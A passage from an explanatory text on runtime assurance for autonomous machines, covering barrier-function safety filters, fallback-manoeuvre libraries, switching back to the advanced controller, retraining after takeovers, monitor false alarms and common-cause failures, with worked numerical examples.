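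Many filters use a **control barrier function**, a function *h* of the state that is positive inside a recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

*h*′ ≥ −α*h*

Here *h*′ is the change in *h* per second and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The closer the machine is to the edge, the more slowly *h* may fall, and at the edge *h* may not fall at all. At every step, the filter chooses the command closest to the advanced controller's command that satisfies this condition. If the advanced controller's command already satisfies it, the filter passes that command on unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues call this method active set invariance filtering.

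The machine with the equation *x*′ = *x* + *u* shows the difference from a hard switch. Its actuator can set *u* between −1 and 1, and it can recover from any state between −1 and 1. A suitable function is *h* = 1 − *x*². With α = 2, the condition for positive *x* becomes

*u* ≤ (1 − 2*x*²) / *x*

Suppose the advanced controller keeps commanding *u* = 1, which drives the machine outwards as hard as possible. A hard switch that allows for a 50-millisecond delay switches to the baseline at *x* = 0.90. The table gives the command that reaches the actuator in each design.

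| State *x* | Command with the filter | Command with the hard switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | −0.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.85 | −1.00 |

Under the filter, the machine approaches 1 ever more slowly and never passes it. The filter is gentler than the switch, but it starts changing commands much earlier, just beyond 0.50. Designers can delay this with a larger α. With α = 10, the filter changes no commands up to 0.83 and then corrects more sharply.

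A filter based on the safe set, which extends to *x* = 2, would fail just as a hard switch would. With *h* = 4 − *x*² and α = 2, the condition would require a correction stronger than −1 beyond *x* = 1.69. The actuator cannot deliver that, so no permitted command would satisfy the condition, and the machine would drift past its safety limit.

Because a filter searches all possible commands, it can sometimes protect a larger region than a switch to one fixed baseline. But it needs the derivatives of *h* and usually more computing power. Engineers also have to trust the optimisation solver, since its output goes straight to the actuators.

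### Choosing among several fallback manoeuvres

A car must switch to its baseline controller earlier if that controller can only brake than if it can also swerve. At 30 metres per second, braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 metres. Moving 3 metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes about 1.1 seconds, during which the car travels 33 metres. If the next lane is free, a decision module that can choose either manoeuvre can therefore wait much longer before switching. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular rule for such systems, which is to wait until the last moment at which some manoeuvre still works and then start that manoeuvre.

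Having several manoeuvres also helps when conditions make one of them useless. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, combine a library of fallback manoeuvres with a safety filter (CBF stands for control barrier function). The library might contain a stop, a lane change to either side, and the advanced controller's own plan. At every step, the system does the following:

1. It simulates each manoeuvre for a few seconds from the current state, and records how close the machine would come to breaking a safety limit.
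2. It discards every manoeuvre that would break a limit.
3. For each remaining manoeuvre, it works out which commands the machine could carry out now while keeping that manoeuvre available. It discards any manoeuvre for which there are none.
4. It selects the manoeuvre that leaves the widest range of commands.
5. From that range, it carries out the command closest to the advanced controller's.

The selected manoeuvre normally only determines how far the advanced controller may go, and the system does not carry it out. If no manoeuvre passes, the system carries out the one with the best safety margin, without any guarantee.

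Including the advanced controller's own plan among the fallbacks removes one cause of needless intervention. A filter with a single fallback may restrict a safe plan because the plan would make that fallback impossible. For example, a filter that relies on braking could slow a car that is already steering safely around an obstacle.

Kim and colleagues compared their method with several others in simulation, with 100 trials per task. In the table, a trial counts as failed if the machine collided, the filter found no permitted command, or, in the hospital, the robot ran out of time.

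| Task | Best method with one fallback | Full library, choosing the smallest immediate change | Full library, choosing the widest range of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a hospital corridor | 86% failed | 99% failed | 14% failed |
| Car meeting black ice at 10 metres per second | 14% failed | 34% failed | 0% failed |
| Drone in a warehouse, simplified physics | 68% failed | 82% failed | 0% failed |
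| Drone among 48 moving obstacles, fuller physics | 1% failed | 16% failed | 0% failed |

In the hospital, stretchers came down the corridor at 3 metres per second, faster than the robot could drive, and left no room to pass. A robot that stopped or backed away would still be in their path. The successful method added manoeuvres into nearby rooms, and the robot waited in one until the stretchers had passed.

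The version that failed 99% of the time had the same manoeuvres available, but at each step it chose the one that changed the advanced controller's command least. The robot therefore tended to continue along the corridor until it was too late to turn off. Changing the command as little as possible can be a poor rule for choosing a fallback, even though it works well for adjusting a command once the fallback is chosen.

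The highway test resembles the braking example. Braking was a valid fallback on the normal road, but the friction coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.25 on the ice, and the system detected the change only when the car got there. Methods that relied on braking alone failed in 62% to 78% of trials. The new method had no failures. An earlier method that used several backup manoeuvres also had none, but it took 494 milliseconds per step, in which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels almost 5 metres, while the new method took 6 milliseconds.

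The warehouse test shows how many manoeuvres a library may need. When the drone could choose from four flight directions, besides stopping and its own plan, 8% of trials failed. With 64 directions, none did, and the average computing time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues also prove a condition under which a library is large enough. If some path would keep the drone a metre clear of every obstacle, any library path that always stays less than a metre from that path is also free of collisions.

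These results don't establish a general ranking of the methods, because Kim and colleagues designed the tests so that changes during the run could make initially safe manoeuvres unsafe. Such changes especially disadvantage a method with one fixed fallback. In the last task, where conditions suited the best single-fallback method, the library's advantage was one trial in a hundred. The team also ran the library on two real machines, a rover among three walking people and a drone among simulated obstacles, but did not test the competing methods on them.

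The safety guarantee is also weaker than that of a verified baseline. The simulations covered between 0.75 and 7.2 seconds into the future, and a manoeuvre that is safe for that long may still lead to a collision later. The guarantee holds indefinitely only if the model and the safety limits stay fixed and every manoeuvre in the library is proven to end somewhere the machine can remain safe. An engineer who wants a last resort for all conditions would still need at least one manoeuvre with that proof.

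### Giving control back

In the original Simplex architecture, according to Phan and colleagues, an advanced controller that gave an unrecoverable command was disabled, and the baseline kept control until a person re-enabled it. This suited a factory testing new software, because the old program could run the plant while engineers looked for the bug. It suits a delivery drone less well, because after one bad command near a wall, the baseline would keep the drone slow or stationary for the rest of the trip.

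A **reverse switching condition** determines when the advanced controller gets control back. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design, this happens as soon as the switching condition is false. In the braking example, that would be before the car had stopped. If the car was holding 15 metres per second when the baseline took over with 23.8 metres left, it would slow to 6 metres per second with 5 metres left. The switching condition would then be false, because the distance needed to allow for delays shrinks as the car slows. The advanced controller, which still would not have recognised the obstacle, would take control and drive on, and the decision module would have to take control away again a tenth of a second later.

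The two controllers can sometimes alternate at nearly every check. The machine may remain safe, but it makes little progress, and each hard switch jolts and wears it. To prevent this, engineers require more for switching back than that the condition for switching to the baseline no longer holds. The machine must move well inside the recoverable set before the advanced controller resumes.

Phan and colleagues set separate distances for switching to the baseline and back in a simulated rover that must stay 0.2 metres from obstacles. At its full speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs another 0.2 metres to brake, and a further 0.01 metres allows for gaps between the sensors. The baseline therefore takes over if the next reading would be below 0.41 metres. The advanced controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover can cover the extra 0.4 metres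 in five control steps, so the baseline will not have to take over again immediately.

Mehmood and colleagues derive both thresholds from a control barrier function *h*. They calculate λ, the most that *h* could fall before the next check. The baseline takes over when *h* is below λ, and the advanced controller returns when *h* is above *m*λ, where *m* is greater than 1. A larger *m* means fewer switches but more time under the baseline.

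A system can also decide when to switch back by predicting what the advanced controller would do. Phan and colleagues do this in a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a diabetic patient. The baseline turns off the pump, and the advanced controller regains control if a simulation shows that it would not trigger another takeover in the next ten time units. This can restore control sooner than a rule that accounts for every possible command, but the prediction is only as accurate as the model of the patient. A prediction error could cause another takeover but not an unsafe state, because the condition for switching to the baseline still applies.

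Mehmood, Bak and colleagues explain in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* that the advanced controller in Black-Box Simplex resumes as soon as the decision module finds a new safe plan. Black-Box Simplex has no separate margin for switching back.

Sometimes control should not return automatically. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched designs, which keep the baseline in control until a separate release condition is met. The machine might have to follow the recovery path for a fixed time or reach a particular position, or a person might have to assess the problem and restart the computer. A human check makes sense if damage to the machine may have caused the takeover, because the fault could still be there when the advanced controller resumes.

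### Retraining the controller after a takeover

A stricter return condition delays the baseline's next takeover but does not correct the mistake that led to the last one. If a rover meets the same obstacle at the same angle, its neural network will probably give the same command. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues therefore retrains the network while the baseline is in control.

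During a takeover, the network keeps proposing commands, but none reach the machine. The system simulates each command for one time step. It penalizes the network heavily if the result would have been unrecoverable, and otherwise scores how well the command served the task. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network. Retraining does not affect the safety proof.

In a test with a simulated rover and 12 fixed obstacles, the baseline took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the baseline from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. After retraining, it gave an unrecoverable command in 8 runs instead of 100 and reached its target in 970 instead of 865. Continuing the original training with 3 million more samples helped less, probably because the retraining updates concentrated on situations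 in which the network had gone wrong.

Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network for the artificial pancreas. It gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The rover result better shows what a designer can expect from a reasonably good network, but the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, and the remaining 8 runs would still have needed the baseline.

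The penalty proved essential in a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum. Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with the baseline's command and letting the network learn from the replacement. When tested without the baseline, these networks gave an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. A fallback that corrects a network during training without penalizing it can therefore leave the network dependent on the fallback.

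### Takeovers and crashes in the SOTER drone experiments

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested automatic switching in both directions on a surveillance drone using SOTER, a programming framework that generates the decision module from a description of the two controllers and the safety limits. The module looks two check periods ahead instead of one because the baseline runs on its own schedule, and the second period gives it time to issue its first command before the drone leaves the recoverable set.

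Control returns from the baseline only when the drone is in a smaller region, from which no command could take it out of the recoverable set within two periods. The designers must also show that the baseline always brings the drone into this region eventually. Safety doesn't depend on this, but without it the drone might never finish its mission.

SOTER protects several parts of the drone's software separately, each with its own switch. The battery switch has a particularly wide gap between its thresholds. It triggers a landing when, within two check periods, the charge might otherwise fall below what the drone needs to land from its greatest height. The normal flight plan resumes only when the battery is more than 85% full.

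On a course with four waypoints, the drone took an average of 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, but it could hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the cautious baseline alone and 14 seconds when SOTER switched between the two to protect it.

Desai and colleagues then ran a much longer test in a simulator, using the drone's real autopilot software. Over 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres, a baseline controller took over and prevented a potential failure 109 times. The advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours.

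Desai and colleagues report that in all 34 crashes, the decision module had switched to the baseline, but the computer did not run the baseline program in time for the drone to recover. If these crashes are separate from the 109 successful takeovers, as the paper's wording suggests, the fallback failed in about a quarter of the emergencies. The test left out many of the difficulties of real flight, since the obstacles were stationary and known in advance and there was no wind.

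The crashes don't contradict the safety proof, because the proof assumes that each program runs on schedule. Desai and colleagues used ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee this. They believe a real-time operating system, which is designed to run programs by fixed deadlines, would prevent such crashes, but they left testing this for future work.

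## What triggers the switch when sensors are uncertain

Real sensors never give the decision module exact information about the machine's state. In the opening example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needed 40 metres to stop, and the module switched to the braking program at 41 metres. If the radar overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the module receives a reading of 44 metres at that point and leaves the neural network in control. The module switches two checks later, 37 metres from the lorry, and the car hits it at 5.5 metres per second (20 km/h).

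A wider margin would prevent this collision if the designers knew how wrong the radar could be. It would not help if the radar failed completely or the computer froze. Designers therefore use several kinds of trigger.

### Four kinds of trigger

As described so far, the baseline takes over when a prediction shows that the machine could soon leave the recoverable set. That prediction starts from an estimate of the machine's surroundings, so it misses any danger that the estimate leaves out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, its model may predict a clear path, and the robot may then have too little time to stop.

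Designers also have to choose how far ahead to predict. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares several horizons. Predictions one or two steps ahead came too late, but longer horizons led to more needless interventions. On trips without faults, the false-rejection rate rose from 1% with a one-step horizon to 11% with a six-step horizon. Four steps gave the best compromise, with a rate of 8%.

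A second kind of trigger monitors the computer itself. A program regularly sends a signal, called a heartbeat, to a separate timer, called a watchdog, which triggers the fallback if the signal doesn't arrive in time. A simple watchdog misses a program that is stuck in a short loop and sends its heartbeat too often, but a watchdog with a time window also reacts to signals that arrive too early. According to *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Part 4*, a technical article from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508-2 specifies both types. The standard also recommends self-tests, in which special hardware regularly checks the processor, for example by monitoring its output for a certain bit pattern.

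Heartbeats and self-tests cannot detect a bad decision. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes the monitors on a driverless race car built for speeds of up to 175 mph. It distinguishes code that fails to run, sensors that send bad data or none, and code that runs but produces an unsafe output. A heartbeat detects only the first of these. In the opening example, the neural network would have sent its heartbeat on time while driving the car towards the lorry. The race car therefore has separate checks on data and behaviour. Depending on the fault, it switches to a more reliable data source, blocks the unsafe behaviour or stops.

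The simplest trigger is a measured value crossing a threshold, such as a battery voltage falling too low. This trigger misses every fault that leaves the measured value unchanged. Engineers can also set the threshold incorrectly, as happened with a voltage threshold on the Lunar Trailblazer spacecraft.

The fourth kind of trigger detects unfamiliar inputs, because a neural network is less reliable on data unlike its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this trigger from two related checks, using the example of a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. A novelty detector looks for images unlike the training images. A second monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the conditions the system was designed for, such as weather and position. A third looks for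 signs that the network is making an error, such as a detected object that disappears between two images.

Dario and colleagues stress that novelty is only a rough indicator of error, because a network can succeed on an unfamiliar image and fail on a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many detectors test whether an input produces unusual values inside the network or an unconfident output, rather than measuring novelty directly. If a lorry produces values similar to those for an overhead sign, such a detector does not flag it, no matter how few lorries of that kind were in the training data.

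Because each trigger has these gaps, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the context, the data flow, and the network's response time and outputs together. However, each extra monitor adds false alarms.

### False alarms and missed detections

Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it interrupts the machine without cause about once every 28 hours. Four such monitors together would do so about every 7 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each with one monitor and driving ten hours a day, would have 360 needless takeovers a day. If a car meets a real danger once in 1,000 hours, it would have about 36 false alarms for every real danger.

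Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more faults. Suppose a monitor compares a car's speed from its wheel sensors with its speed from satellite positioning. The difference normally follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second, and a fault shifts it by 1 metre per second. A threshold of 0.95 metres per second gives a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate, but at any single check it misses the fault 40% of the time. A threshold of 0.62 misses it 3% of the time but gives 36 false alarms an hour.

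If the fault persists, later checks can still detect it. With the higher threshold, the chance of missing it five times in a row is about 1%, if the random errors are independent between checks. But five checks take half a second, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time, so designers have to add that distance to the margin.

Using the lower threshold and requiring two breaches in a row works better. The false-alarm rate is again about one in a million, but two checks detect the fault 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the higher threshold. This advantage also depends on errors being independent from one reading to the next. Satellite signals that reflect off a building, for example, may distort many readings in a row.

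*Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes a graded response to breaches instead of a full fallback every time. Under this proposal, a single breach restricts the available actions, persistent breaches bring in a more conservative controller, and sustained high risk requires human approval.

### Planners that try again

The error rate of a single check can be misleading if the advanced controller may respond to a rejection with another proposal. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) analyses this case. The preprint is still a draft, marked version 0.5, and contains proofs but no experiments.

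Many learned planners generate several proposals, and the machine carries out the first one that the decision module accepts. Suppose every proposal is unsafe and the module, which tests each one against noisy data, wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of *k* proposals is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

The table compares this with two other cases: errors that never coincide, which is the worst case, and errors that always coincide.

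| Proposals | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide | Errors that always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 5% |

The planner doesn't have to be designed to defeat the test. Varied proposals and repeated attempts are enough to raise the risk.

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose certifying the whole set of allowed actions at once:

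1. The decision module works out which states the machine could be in, given its sensor data.
2. It allows only actions that are safe in all of those states. If an obstacle could be anywhere between 25 and 31 metres away, an action must be safe at 25 metres.
3. The planner chooses an action. If its choice is not in the allowed set, the baseline takes over.

Repeated attempts no longer add risk, because the planner cannot find an unsafe action in a set that contains none. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal stays within a given limit for every possible planner only if the probability that the set contains any unsafe action is within that limit too.

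For the machine to stay safe whichever planner it uses, four assumptions must hold:

- The planner has no other route to the actuators and cannot weaken the check. A rule that skipped the check whenever the planner reported high confidence would break this assumption.
- Designers have shown in advance that allowed actions and the baseline together keep the machine safe, except with a small probability η.
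- The estimated range of states includes the true state throughout the run, except with a small probability Γ, whichever planner is in use.
- All commands pass through a single check. Several checks on separate actuators would need a new proof.

If the module computes the allowed set by a fixed procedure without random sampling, the total probability of a safety violation is at most Γ + η. The third assumption is easy to get wrong. Suppose engineers estimate 13 quantities and give each a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are correct at once only 51% of the time.

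### When two situations look alike

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any decision module can achieve with ambiguous data. Suppose two situations produce similar sensor readings, and an action is safe in the first but not in the second. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability that the module allows an unsafe action in the second situation, and β is the probability that it refuses the safe action in the first. The term δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations. It is 0 if each reading is as likely in one situation as in the other, and 1 if no reading occurs in both. When δ is small, α and β cannot both be small, so a module that reliably blocks unsafe actions will also often refuse safe ones.

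In the first situation, the module allows the action with probability 1 − β. Its data in the second situation are so similar that this probability can be at most δ lower. Allowing the action in the second situation is an error, so the module makes an error there with probability at least 1 − β − δ.

For example, a car in fog approaches an object that is either an empty cardboard box or a concrete block. It can safely drive on only if the object is a box. Suppose the average strength of the radar reflection differs between the two by half the standard deviation of a reading, which gives a δ of about 0.2. If engineers allow the module to miss only 1% of concrete blocks, it must refuse to let the car drive on for at least 79% of empty boxes. If they accept needless refusals for only 10% of boxes, the module will let the car drive into at least 70% of concrete blocks.

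More readings help if their errors are independent and δ is not exactly 0. A hundred readings would raise δ to 0.99, and the limit would then hardly matter. But at ten readings a second, collecting them would take ten seconds, and a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 200 metres in that time.

The car can still be safe without identifying the object. Designers might rule out one of the situations in advance, for example by running the car only on a fenced track. The module can also restrict the planner to actions that are safe in both situations, such as moving into a free lane. If no such action is available, the baseline controller takes over.

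### Corrupted measurements

A faulty or manipulated sensor is harder to allow for than random noise because its errors may not follow any known statistics. According to *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026), an attack on the sensors can keep a safety filter from acting and still not set off an anomaly detector.

Some filters adjust the safety condition around one estimate of the state, while others use a set of possible states. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that filters based on a single estimate tend to permit collisions as the error grows. Filters based on a set become too restrictive when it is unclear on which side to pass an obstacle. If the obstacle might be slightly to the left or right, neither swerve is safe in both cases, and the machine may have to stop.

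A filter can avoid unnecessary caution by being conservative only where its sensors are unreliable. *GUARDIAN* (2026) calculates how sensitive the state estimate is to disturbed measurements in each position and adjusts the filter accordingly. In tests with manipulated inputs to the perception system, this filter kept the machine safe on every trajectory, while a standard filter did not.

Al-Eryani asks when a decision module can still be trusted if some of its measurements are corrupted. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, and at most one is corrupt. If two report 30 metres and the third reports 60, the module can ignore the third. With only two sensors, it could not tell which was wrong. In general, if *q* measurements may be corrupt, the measurements left after removing any 2*q* must still determine the state. The module can then keep the machine safe without interrupting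 the advanced controller unnecessarily. Al-Eryani also shows that the measurements only have to determine whether the machine is within its safe limits, not its full state.

If the measurements don't meet this condition, the module can still switch whenever any state consistent with its data is too close to the limit. In a simulated mobile phone network, this rule kept the load within its safe range. A monitor that relied on a single state consistent with the data, chosen by the attacker, let the load leave that range after 16 steps. However, under the cautious rule, an attacker who can push the system close enough to its limit can force the fallback at will.

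These results assume measurements without noise. With noise, the module will sometimes wrongly rule out the true state, and the more often this happens, the weaker the safety guarantee. Measurements that an attacker cannot influence help a great deal. In the simulated network, three such measurements raised the number of corrupt measurements the system could tolerate from two to six. A backup that shares all its sensors with the planner has no independent measurements of this kind.

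### What the guarantees of failure detectors cover

Many recent failure detectors are built for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These detectors continually calculate a score for how likely the robot is to fail, and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets that threshold without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

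Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these 99 values. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this approach to limit the probability of any false alarm during a whole successful run, rather than at each check. This keeps the probability from accumulating over thousands of checks, but false alarms still add up over many runs. If 5% of runs have a false alarm, a robot that completes a task every minute could have three an hour.

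The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead limits the miss rate by calibrating a warning system on unsafe examples. In its tests, the miss rate stayed near the 5% target when the proportions of two kinds of failure changed, as long as the collected data included both. When the data lacked one kind, misses increased as that kind became more common.

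Both guarantees depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the environment or in operators' behaviour break this assumption, so the guarantee does not strictly hold in use. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that using the calibrated limits to adjust a controller can also break the assumption, because the controller's new behaviour may produce different data. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treats its error level as approximate because its threshold leaves out a correction that the exact guarantee requires.

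Engineers can use statistical tests to detect changes in the data, but these tests can fail too. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a drastic change can leave a test's statistics looking exactly as they did before. Engineers can therefore treat an alarm as evidence of a change, but they can't assume that conditions are the same just because there was no alarm.

A more practical response is to include likely changes in the training and calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions. They measured how well the detector separated failures from successes on a scale where 1 is perfect and a detector that always predicts failure scores 0. On a real robot arm, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.67 with one control model and from 0.26 to 0.38 with another. The detector for the second model was still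 poor. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, was 0.54, below the 0.73 it would have got by predicting failure every time.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Even an accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late or if the response is worse than the failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They saved the simulation's state throughout each run, then tried different responses from each saved state.

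OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs on the main set of tasks. Only 14 of those runs had any point from which continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. A scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and drew back, raised that number to 33. The last such point typically came at step 64 of 220, but a monitor for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. The same recovery script worsened results in some other tests, so a fallback that helps one controller may not help another.

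Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it was worth stopping the robot and starting again after an alarm. They counted one restart as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. In 1,000 runs of OpenVLA-OFT, about 137 would fail, and the monitor would catch 121 of them. Stopping those 121 early would save the equivalent of about 11 restarts. Each false alarm would waste the equivalent of about 1.24 restarts, because the robot would also have to repeat the task. The savings would therefore offset only 9 false alarms in 863 successful runs, or 1%.

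The researchers set the monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but on new runs the rate was 7.25% with OpenVLA-OFT and 7.04% with π0.5. A detector that used OpenVLA-OFT's internal values reached 26.5%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would cost more than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%. On the main tasks, none of the monitors was shown to cost less than never intervening. When the researchers weakened the controller so that it failed more often, the detector based on internal values saved money in three of six tests.

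These figures do not apply directly to a car or an aircraft. Every failure in the simulations was a robot running out of time, so an early stop saved only a few seconds of work. If a failure could damage the machine or injure someone, preventing it would be worth far more, and engineers could accept many more false alarms.

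## Why the fallback counts as the last line of defence

Many false alarms are justified in switching a car to its fallback, because little else can prevent a crash once the planner has made a bad decision. Developers train the planner on more situations, test it before release and monitor it on the road so that it makes fewer bad decisions and the car needs its fallback less often. These measures don't help after the switch, when the baseline controller is driving and no other automatic system is ready to replace it.

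The 34 crashes in the SOTER drone simulations happened after the switch to the baseline controller. Adding a third controller would not remove the problem, because it would need its own switch and would then be the last layer.

### What still stands behind the fallback

The car in the opening example switches to its braking program 41 metres from the lorry, at 20 metres per second. If the brakes don't respond, it hits the lorry about two seconds later. A remote operator who needs five seconds to understand the scene and send a command would be about three seconds too late.

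Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones act in time, but they only limit the injuries from a crash. They are also not fully independent of the earlier layers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that crash protection may work differently against a truck than against another car. It concludes that a car's ability to track other vehicles and the injuries in a collision are statistically dependent, which raises the overall risk.

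Remote operators are more useful after the fallback has worked. Once the car has stopped, an operator can take a minute to decide what it should do next. But if one fault stops a whole fleet, hundreds of cars may need an operator at once.

A spacecraft's ground team is in a similar position. A radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to cover 225 million kilometres, roughly the average distance to Mars, so at least 25 minutes pass between the spacecraft sending a distress signal and receiving a command. That is soon enough if the spacecraft is stable and has power, but too late if the battery runs out in 20 minutes. The ground team can therefore rescue a spacecraft only while safe mode keeps it working and able to receive commands.

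For most machines, the fallback is the last automatic layer that can prevent an accident, though people and equipment may still limit the damage if it fails. A fenced industrial robot is an exception, because the fence is always in place and needs no time to react.

### The arithmetic of independent layers

Suppose a car's planner makes a decision that requires the fallback once in 1,000 hours. Engineers call each such event a demand. Suppose also that the fallback fails on one demand in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the car has an accident at a rate of

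0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per hour

or once in a million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have one accident every 100 days.

Now suppose that 5% of the demands have a cause that also disables the fallback. For example, a power fault might corrupt the planner's output and shut down the computer that runs the baseline. The fallback always fails on those demands, and it still fails on one in 1,000 of the others:

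0.001 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.000051 per hour

The accident rate is 51 times higher, and the fleet has an accident about every two days.

| Share of demands that also disable the fallback | Average time between accidents | Accident rate compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 hours | 1 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 hours | 2 times |
| 1% | 91,000 hours | 11 times |
| 5% | 19,600 hours | 51 times |
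| 10% | 9,900 hours | 101 times |

With a 5% share, making the fallback ten times more reliable on the other demands would reduce the accident rate by less than 2%. Cutting the share to 1% would reduce the rate by 78%.

The 5% is only an illustration, and engineers have to estimate the real share for each machine.

A **common-cause failure** is one fault or condition that disables both the main system and its backup. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, explains that such a failure requires a cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives the example of an aircraft engine that bursts and throws out debris, which may destroy several components at once. Engineers can try to prevent the burst, or they can remove the coupling by placing the backup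 where the debris won't hit it.

Shared software can also cause a primary system and its backup to fail together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) identifies a lack of diversity as a key factor in the 2003 North American blackout, because backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

### A separate computer

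Early Simplex designs ran both controllers and the decision module as programs on one computer. If the operating system froze, all three stopped. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee is valid only if the baseline and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle.

*The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) therefore moves these two parts to separate hardware. In this design, called **System-Level Simplex**, they run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task, while the advanced controller stays on an ordinary processor. In tests on an inverted pendulum, the design withstood deliberate faults in both the control software and the operating system. Bak and colleagues also applied it to a pacemaker.

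Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, extended the design to protect machines from malicious software. Their example was Stuxnet, a computer worm that took over industrial controllers and damaged the equipment by changing the speed of its motors. In their prototype, a desktop computer runs the advanced controller for an inverted pendulum, and an FPGA sits between the computer and the motor:

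1. The computer sends its command to the FPGA, along with timing messages that mark the start and end of each calculation.
2. The FPGA compares the time between these messages with the normal range, 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds.
3. It also checks whether the pendulum is in danger of falling or the cart is too far from the centre of its track.
4. If either check fails, the FPGA sends the motor its own baseline command instead.

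The timing check works because malicious code takes time to run. When the researchers added instructions to imitate such code, the FPGA could detect the change within 5.7 microseconds. A decision module that monitored only the pendulum needed five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect an attack (a table in the same paper gives 10 milliseconds). An attacker who imitated the normal timing would still face the check on the pendulum.

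Separate hardware costs more than a second program, and engineers have to plan for it from the start. Mohan and colleagues say their design can't be used on a machine that has no place for a decision module between the controller and the equipment. The timing check also requires software with very regular running times. To get this regularity on a desktop computer, the researchers disabled interrupts and switched off one of the four processor cores. Engineers would have to update the timing range whenever they upgraded the advanced controller.

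The second computer doesn't need to be powerful, because the baseline performs only a reduced function. For machines with a single processor, *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) proposes restarting the whole computer after a fault. This removes the need for a second computer, but the machine has to stay recoverable during the restart. In the one-number example from the section on proof methods, half a second without a command would reduce the recoverable limit from 1 to 0.61.

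### Separate power, sensors and software

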